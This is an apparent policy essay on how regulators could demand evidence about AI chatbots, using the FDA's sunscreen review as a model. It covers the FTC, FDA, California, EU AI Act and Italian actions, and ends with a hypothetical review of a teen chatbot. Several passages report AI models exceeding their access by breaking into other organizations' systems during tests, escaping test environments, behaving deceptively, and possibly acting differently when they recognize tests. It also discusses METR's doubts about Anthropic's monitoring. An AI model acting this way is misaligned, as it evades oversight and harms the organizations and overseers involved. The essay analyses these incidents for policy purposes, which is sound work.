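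Nobody can measure this risk directly, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on a series of claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment of a kind Anthropic has not discovered is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour across the board. It also argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in some situations. If several of these claims are wrong, the risk could be much higher than the rating suggests.

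METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

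*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, so it is hard to tell how they would have behaved if they had known the systems were real. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents.

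METR's finding resembles the FDA's decision to put oxybenzone in the insufficient-data category. In both cases, the reviewers found the evidence too weak to support a confident claim of safety, and the product stayed in use. Unlike the FDA, METR also gave a best guess about the risk, agreeing that it was low. That guess helps people who have to decide what to do now, but citing it alone leaves out METR's judgment that the evidence was weak.

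The missing evidence is also harder to obtain for AI models than for sunscreen filters. The FDA could give sunscreen makers a list of studies, and toxicologists broadly know how to run and interpret them. METR doubted whether Anthropic's methods would reveal the problem if it existed, so running the same tests more often would not be enough. Unlike a chemical, a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment and says that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

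Any reassurance about AI products will also go out of date faster. Oxybenzone is the same molecule the FDA's panel reviewed in 1978, so a good study from that time would still apply. METR accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

The two reviews also differ in who can see the evidence. A GRASE finding must rest on public evidence, but Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

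METR later received much wider access to study a different question, which was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could see much less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

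## What regulators can already demand from AI companies

METR could examine Anthropic's internal evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. Regulators in the United States and Europe can compel AI companies to hand over evidence, and a few can take a product off the market. Most regulators can obtain only information a company already has, which would leave large gaps in the research on heavy users and teenagers. The table lists the main powers as they stood in early December 2026.

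| Power | What the regulator can obtain | If the company refuses | The product meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC section 6(b) order | Written answers and existing records | Lawsuit, then a penalty for each day | Stays available |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Records, written answers and testimony | Court order, then penalties for contempt | Stays available unless a court intervenes |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Sales are unlawful | Unavailable until the FDA authorises it, if it needs review |
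| California's SB 243 | Yearly counts of crisis referrals | Injured users can sue over violations | Stays available |
| State laws on frontier models | Safety plans and incident reports | Fines | Stays available |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Records, and access to the model for testing | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Stays available unless the Commission restricts it |
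| EU data protection law | Records and changes to the service | Fines, or a ban on using personal data | May have to close |

### The FTC's orders to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots (FTC, 2025). The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The order defines a companion as a program that can simulate human-like communication by offering, for example, emotional support, advice or entertainment, so it can cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

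The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to file a sworn report. Among other things, the company had to provide:

- the number of minutes users spend with the chatbot each day, including the 95th percentile, for each age group and month,
- complaints about the chatbot, and how many of them involved harm to minors,
- every safeguard it had considered or tested, with its reasons for any it rejected,
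- all research on a possible link between the chatbot and harm, including the number and ages of the people studied, the methods and the findings.

These records could fill some of the gaps in the published studies. Participants in the trial by MIT and OpenAI used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and the figures for the 95th percentile would show how far that is from heavy use, including among teenagers. The order also counts A/B tests as research. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a product, so the companies may already have results from randomised experiments much larger than any academic trial. But companies usually run such tests to see what keeps people using a product. Unless the companies also measured loneliness or depression, regulators would learn little about health from the results.

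A company must answer the FTC from information in its possession or control, and must explain why if it can't answer fully. The FTC did not ask for new studies, so a company that never looked for harm can truthfully report that it has no research on it.

If a company ignores an order, the FTC can send a notice of default and sue. The company owes a penalty for each day after a 30-day grace period (FTC, 2025). The chatbot stays available throughout. The FTC will publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so outside researchers may not be able to check the studies behind its conclusions.

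The FTC has not yet published its findings. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that the companies were cooperating, that data was arriving and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year" (2027). A study of this kind usually takes the agency about five years. Ferguson said he had chosen a small number of companies because he did not want to describe an industry that had since changed. Even on that schedule, the models covered in the companies' 2025 answers will be several generations old when the report appears.

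During any long study, the company that holds the records may also cease to exist before a regulator has its next question. One example comes from a single commentator, the blogger Brinsa, who cites a bankruptcy filing in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* and reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories.

### Demands that can lead to a lawsuit

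When the FTC suspects a violation, it can use a stronger tool, the civil investigative demand, to require documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each demand was more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, after incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026,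 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC can act on what it finds only if it shows that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The burden of proof is the reverse of the one for sunscreen, so the FTC can't call a chatbot unfair just because nobody has studied it. It would have to argue that injury is at least likely, but the trials so far have found little average harm.

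Deception is easier to prove, because the FTC only has to show that a company misled people about something that mattered to them. If a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers and its own tests suggested otherwise, the FTC would not need to prove that any teenager was harmed. On the day the FTC sent its October demands, state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

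Ferguson told MLex that he wanted to understand the chatbot market before suing anyone in it. Families, however, had filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies by June 2026. Lawsuits can reveal internal records, but those records usually cover only one person's conversations with one product.

### The line between a device and a wellness product

The FDA can demand much more than the FTC, but only for a product that counts as a medical device. As with sunscreen, the classification depends on what the seller intends the product to do. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, including a psychiatric one. In 2016 Congress excluded from the device definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. An app intended to treat depression therefore falls under the FDA's device rules,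 while one intended to help people "feel less stressed" may not.

The FDA's outside advisers met on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by then, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. Officials distinguished between software that is not a device, low-risk functions for which the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, and devices that need review before sale. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not cover widely available generative AI tools.

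That left out most of the chatbots people use for mental health advice. GAO's *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 briefing by Congress's audit agency, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot this way in 2025. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's advisers about products that companies market for other purposes but people use as mental health tools.

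Speakers disagreed about whether the FDA should change where it draws the line between wellness products and medical devices. Sneha Dave, who runs a group for young patients with chronic illness, asked the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, said the two categories overlap because a vulnerable person can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at the company behind a chatbot called Ash, replied that a well-designed wellness product could remain low risk under the existing rules. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them. Zuckerman's objection seems stronger where serious illness is concerned, because a disclaimer doesn't change who uses the product or how ill they are.

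For products that count as medical devices, the FDA's advisers wanted the kind of evidence that chatbots in general lack. They considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression, then versions sold without a prescription or used by children. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records their support for long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. For children and adolescents, they wanted large controlled trials run by specialists.

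They also doubted that a waiting list was the right comparison. People who know they are waiting for treatment may feel worse or report more symptoms, which makes the treatment look better. A randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, used a waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built Therabot, told the meeting that it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in that trial.

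The FDA can keep asking for evidence after authorising a device. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order the maker of certain moderate- and high-risk devices to collect data on patients. One ground for an order is that the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The maker has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start. The FDA can normally require up to three years of follow-up, which would be long enough to show, for example, whether patients withdraw from their friends.

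But a company can avoid all of this by saying that its chatbot is for companionship and leaving depression out of its advertising, even though its users may be just as depressed.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California regulates companion chatbots whether or not they claim to treat a health condition. Under SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer people at risk to crisis services. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

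From 1 July 2027, companies must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year. They must describe their procedures and say how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The state will publish the data.

This will create a regular public record where there has been almost none, but the count has the same weakness as OpenAI's estimates of distress. A company's referrals could rise because more users are suicidal, because its software detects them better, or because it has more users. The law does not require companies to find out what happened to the people they referred.

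Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they don't have to wait for a regulator to act. The plaintiff still has to show that the violation caused an injury, and research has not established causation for most suspected harms.

Other states have followed. At least seven had restricted how chatbots interact with minors by June 2026, according to MLex. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills that legislators had introduced by August. She warned that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to comply with and might not protect children. She preferred transparency, parental controls and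 safeguards aimed at documented harms. Limiting safeguards to documented harms would leave little room to act on harms that researchers suspect but have not confirmed.

### State laws on the most capable models

Three states have passed laws about a different danger, that the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, could cause a catastrophe. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and follow them. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1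 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration for developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and, unlike METR's review of Anthropic, will not require the company's consent.

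These laws do little about slow or widely scattered harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot made a million teenagers slightly lonelier over five years, there would be no incident to trigger the 15-day reporting deadline.

The reporting rules are useful for the risk that METR reviewed. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The deadlines run from a specific event, so it is clear when a company is late. None of the three laws requires a developer to withdraw its model while the state investigates a report.

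In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Ferguson co-chairs, also told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix the problems. This federal requirement came from the administration, whereas the state requirements are statutes with set deadlines and penalties. MLex reported that efforts in Washington to stop states from passing AI laws were faltering in June, but Congress could still override the state laws.

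### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems used in sensitive areas and for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its closest equivalent to post-market surveillance of medicines is in Articles 72 and 73, which apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in certain medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate the incident and correct the problem.

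An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, most companion chatbots will probably fall outside Articles 72 and 73, because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. The reporting duty also applies only once a provider has established that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. That link is much easier to establish when a system misreads a scan than when depression develops over a year in someone who also changed schools.

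The Act's rules for general-purpose models have more force at present. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had three powers that it can use in turn:

- Under Article 91, it can request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider is complying. The request sets a deadline.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
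- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply or to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading information or denies access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The model stays on the market unless the Commission takes the last step.

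Providers of the most powerful models also have continuing duties to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Signatories also agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes the covert persuasion that Velez and colleagues tested.

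### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using these powers within about two months. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

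By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing their replies. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

The Commission may not have the authority to go further. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover them. If they are right, the Commission could question a company about the model it sells but not about what went wrong while testing the next one. However, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. California's law is clearer because it expressly covers risks from models that a developer uses internally.

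### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy showed in 2023 that a regulator could force a widely used AI product offline before negotiating with its maker. On 30 March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training its models on such data, told people too little about how it used their data and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT can't run without processing what people type, so OpenAI blocked access in Italy.

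In April the Garante published the conditions for lifting the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to submit a plan for stronger age checks by the end of May and carry it out by the end of September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after about four weeks.

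The deadline worked because OpenAI was losing users every day it failed to comply. American sunscreen makers had no such reason to hurry. But the Garante's conditions were also far easier to meet, because none required evidence about users' health. OpenAI could write a privacy notice and add an age question in a month, while a trial of ChatGPT's effects on teenagers would take a year or more.

The suspension disrupted work, though perhaps only briefly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy turned to tools for getting round internet blocks. A suspension of a few weeks may therefore reduce exposure less than it appears to, particularly among people who most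 want the product. Suddenly losing a companion chatbot could also harm someone who relies on it every evening.

The later penalties have had mixed results. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante had also blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age checks.

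In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data and blocked the chatbot. The block came within days of the request because the regulator could act on the inadequate answer without first proving that the chatbot had harmed anyone.

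### Who can order a new study

Among these authorities, the FDA has the clearest power to make a company study how its product affects people. It can require trials before a therapy chatbot goes on sale and follow-up afterwards, but only if the chatbot counts as a medical device.

The European Commission can generate new evidence by running its own tests on a model. Its experts could, for example, simulate thousands of conversations with suicidal teenagers and count the dangerous replies. Because the teenagers are simulated, such a test would not show whether real teenagers who talk to the model for a year become more isolated. The evaluations that the EU AI Act requires providers to run on their most powerful models have the same limit. An audit under the Illinois law would examine a developer's safety practices, not its users' health.

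The FTC can require research indirectly, because under its advertising rules a company needs scientific evidence for any health claim it makes. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that barred POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, from claiming that its products treat or prevent disease unless it had at least one randomised trial supporting the claim. The FTC could apply the same standard to a company that advertised its chatbot as a treatment for depression. The company could then run a trial or drop the claim, and dropping it would be much cheaper.

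The remaining powers mostly let regulators obtain existing records. The FTC can collect every internal study of loneliness that OpenAI has run, and California can count the company's crisis referrals, but neither can use those powers to make OpenAI recruit a thousand heavy users and ask half of them to cut back. A regulator could try to negotiate such a study as part of a settlement, but it would first need a case strong enough to make the company want to settle.

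## Applying a sunscreen-style review to an AI product

Even a regulator that could order new studies of a chatbot would have to decide what happens to the product while researchers do them. It could follow the FDA's handling of sunscreen and leave the product on sale, say that the evidence is insufficient and ask the makers for more. This approach can be called "conditional review." Writers on AI policy have often drawn on the FDA's example, but mainly its approval of new drugs and high-risk medical devices. None of them appears to have used the sunscreen review.

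The argument for following the sunscreen precedent has five premises:

- Very large numbers of people already use the product.
- The product has real benefits, which people would lose if regulators withdrew it.
- It could plausibly cause harm, but nobody has confirmed that it does.
- The makers are in the best position to produce the missing evidence.
- Any harm that occurs during the wait will be tolerable.

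If all five are true, withdrawing the product would impose a known loss to prevent a harm that may not exist. But this only justifies waiting for a limited time. The FDA asked for the sunscreen data in 2019, and a good argument for waiting two years becomes a poor one when the wait reaches seven, because people continue to be exposed while the data is missing.

### How well the argument fits companion chatbots

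Companion chatbots are widely used. According to *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), 72 percent of American teenagers have used one, and more than half say they do so regularly. About one in three use them for social interaction and emotional support, according to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people. Suddenly withdrawing a widely used product would be disruptive, but reviewing it leniently for that reason creates a bad incentive. The FDA left twelve old filters on sale and kept eight newer ones with similar gaps in their evidence off the market. An AI company that expected the same treatment would want to sign up as many users as possible before anyone asked for a study.

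The benefits of companion chatbots are much less certain than those of sunscreen. A randomised trial showed that daily sunscreen prevents a common skin cancer, whereas the chatbot trials have mostly found short-lived relief from loneliness in adults. Like people who avoid oxybenzone, teenagers also have an alternative. They could use a general assistant, which might be safer in a crisis. The *SoK* review cites a study of 25 chatbots in simulated conversations with adolescents about self-harm, sexual assault and substance use. Companion chatbots gave less appropriate replies than general ones and were worse at referring users to help. The case against withdrawal is stronger for general assistants, because withdrawing one would also take away help with schoolwork and programming.

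There is enough evidence to take the suspected harm seriously. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which presents a way to test chatbots' replies to adolescents, cites research that found signs of attachment to AI companions in this age group. Nobody knows how common such attachment is or how it affects adolescents. Two adolescents have also killed themselves after prolonged conversations with AI companions.

A regulator would still need a minimum standard for calling a harm plausible, because someone can imagine one from almost any product. The FDA had measurements of oxybenzone in blood and breast milk before it asked for more cancer studies. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a randomised trial that found growing attachment, or several crises in which the transcripts show the chatbot encouraging the user.

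AI companies can produce some kinds of evidence far more easily than sunscreen makers can. They keep records of conversations and can run A/B tests. They also have less reason to worry about free riders, because a company that pays to study its own chatbot does not clear a competitor's. (The exception is a group of apps built on the same underlying model.)

But a company's records cover only part of what researchers need. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three sources of information about a model after release: how developers build it into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. Companies know much less about effects than about use. If a teenager stops logging in, the company cannot tell whether she has made new friends or gone into hospital. Linking chatbot records to health outcomes would mean combining data from separate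 organisations. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) identifies this and privacy as obstacles.

Companies also have a stake in the answer. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objects that the companies racing to release AI products also decide whether those products are safe, while drug companies must run their trials under the FDA's rules. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts drug monitoring to AI, would require evaluators to be financially independent of the companies. The makers are well placed to pay for a study and provide access to the product, but someone else should approve the design and analyse the results.

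The hardest condition to meet is that any harm during the wait should be tolerable. If a filter slightly raises the risk of cancer, another year of use adds a little to each person's risk. A chatbot might do slow damage too, for example by taking the place of friends, but it could also contribute to a suicide in a single evening. Conditional review is acceptable for a companion chatbot only if, from the first day, the company takes precautions against sudden harm.

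A sunscreen-style review is poorly suited to the risk that a highly capable model could cause a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, warn that society may find it hard to recover if the most severe risks materialise while regulators are still learning. A study that starts after the product is in use cannot prevent a disaster that happens before the results arrive. Evidence also comes too late if someone has already copied and released the model, because the regulator can no longer withdraw it.

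### A changing model and an uncertain dose

Unlike sunscreen filters, AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an Out of Control newsletter article that opposes FDA-style approval. A two-year study could outlast the model it began with. Companies can also change a model's behaviour between releases. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that AI rules often call for disclosure or a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either word.

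Carpenter and Ezell explain that researchers can combine results from thousands of patients because those patients took the same drug. If a chatbot's users had different versions with different instructions, their combined results might not describe any version accurately.

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by studying a product's features instead of a particular model. A companion chatbot might remember personal details, express affection or send the first message of the day. In a trial, researchers could switch these features on for one group and off for another, with both groups using the same model at any given time. If the company upgraded the model halfway through, both groups would get the upgrade, and the comparison would still be fair. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth in a similar way. The trial's results might not apply to a much more capable model, but they would remain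 useful for longer than those from a study of one release.

There is also no agreed measure of what counts as a high dose of chatbot use. The FDA could specify 2 milligrams of sunscreen per square centimetre of skin and compare the resulting blood levels with those of rats. Minutes per day, the obvious equivalent for a chatbot, would treat 40 minutes of algebra and 40 minutes of simulated romance as the same exposure. *The Watchtower Imperative* gives the example of a jump in session length, which might reflect healthy engagement in adults but dependency in adolescents. Researchers would have to record the time, the topic and the user's age together. Even then they could not calculate a margin of safety, because no animal study can establish how much conversation is harmless.

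But AI studies can be much faster than two-year cancer studies in rats. Velez and colleagues needed only eight weeks to test covert persuasion. Effects on friendship or depression would take longer to appear, but a company could begin a trial among its existing users without building a laboratory or waiting for animals.

### The debate over an FDA for AI

Most proposals for an "FDA for AI" call for approval before release, which is stricter than conditional review. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt proposed a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. The maker would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures would prevent misuse. Tutt argued that lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation correct most faulty products fast enough. They work badly when the harm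 is rare or takes years to appear, because it is hard to trace responsibility. It is similarly hard to trace a user's loneliness to a chatbot.

One of his examples is thalidomide, a sedative that an American company applied in 1960 to sell. The FDA delayed its approval for about a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even basic animal tests. During the delay, it emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. It disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States, where the company had distributed it for experimental use.

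Critics of the FDA point to the opposite mistake, approving drugs too late. Out of Control notes that the agency first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays in approving this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Such deaths attract less attention than birth defects because nobody can identify the patients an earlier approval would have saved.

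Conditional review avoids much of this loss because people can keep using the product, but the regulator gives up its strongest means of getting evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that companies have most reason to cooperate before a product enters the market, and that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research (31 percent). The sunscreen review had the same weakness, and so would a chatbot review that relied on companies' promises to do research later.

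Advocates of FDA-style rules disagree about what regulators should examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends an approval stage for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. A flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it. AI Now thinks the FDA's approach works best on finished applications, because a regulator can test whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. It considers a foundation model's possible harms too open-ended to test for in advance. For companion chatbots, AI Now's approach is more practical, because the question is how a specific product affects the teenagers who use it.

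Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let approval work for drugs. Regulators can identify the product and the company, observe the tests, measure the main risks and detect unapproved sales. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions, mainly because there are no well-established measures of catastrophic risk and testing rules would be hard to enforce. A companion chatbot comes closer because it has a known operator and many users, and psychologists already have questionnaires for depression and loneliness.

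Both sides worry that companies could gain too much influence over their regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends funding independent oversight through compulsory industry fees. AI Now warns that the FDA's fee system gives companies leverage because the agency must account for its budget to the companies it reviews. Tutt preferred the risk of industry influence to having many agencies that fail to act. In a conditional review, companies would probably use their influence to get repeated extensions, each with a reasonable excuse.

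The cost of complying is another concern. Woebot Health, which made one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its consumer app in 2025. According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), its founder blamed the cost of meeting FDA requirements and the arrival of newer AI models that the agency had not worked out how to regulate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users.

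The idea of approving AI like a drug gained new attention in 2026. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that companies should release future models after they have been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then played down the remark. In October, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had called for a similar system.

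The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes such a system but thinks the informal alternative may be worse. According to Cato, the White House used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, although its evaluation process was officially voluntary. Anthropic shut the models down and later restored Fable with new restrictions. Cato objects that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Under a formal process, regulators would at least have to publish their reasons and allow an appeal. Conditional review needs the same protections, since a company cannot supply missing evidence until the regulator says what is missing.

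Other researchers focus on monitoring products after release. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found plans for such monitoring in only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the FDA. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that the regulator run a reporting system like the one for side effects of medicines, so that a company cannot hide bad reports. The system would cover "the deployed system as actually used", which makes sense when the model keeps changing. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, calls for monitoring general chatbots as well as those designed for clinical use.

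Monitoring could reveal a new danger quickly, but the numbers it tracks, like California's counts of crisis referrals, can rise for reasons other than harm. A conditional review therefore needs both monitoring to detect warning signs and a trial to find their cause.

### A hypothetical review of a chatbot for teenagers

Suppose a companion chatbot has two million American users aged 13 to 17, and a regulator has the legal power to order a study. The table shows how a review might work. The product, limits and dates are invented.

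| Step | What happened with sunscreen | What could happen with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of absorption and much heavier use | A measured warning sign in a product with over a million users under 18 |
| Provisional category | Insufficient data | Insufficient data for users under 18 |
| Studies | The FDA listed them and companies volunteered | The company must pay for two randomised comparisons |
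| Interim limits | None on the twelve filters | Crisis procedures, regular breaks and no simulated romance |
| Deadline | No fixed date | 90 days for a study plan, 18 months for results |
| If the data do not arrive | Sales continue until the FDA acts | Companion features switch off for users under 18 |
| Public wording | The filters have not been found unsafe | A statement of what is unknown, with a cautious option |
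| Exit | The FDA decides when the evidence is sufficient | The results meet limits set in advance |
| Changes to the product | A new lotion can use the same filters | A new model keeps the same category and deadline |

The threshold of a million young users would exempt small companies, and the regulator could not order studies without a warning sign. Suppose that sign is a four-week trial in which users became more attached to the chatbot. The regulator would then classify the product as having insufficient data for users under 18 only, because the evidence about them is thinnest. As with oxybenzone, this classification would not be a finding of harm.

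The interim limits should guard against sudden harm without assuming an answer to whether companion chatbots cause loneliness, which takes longer to study. A crisis procedure is worth having either way. Banning simulated romance for minors is more debatable, but testing the effects of that feature on a 13-year-old would be especially hard to justify.

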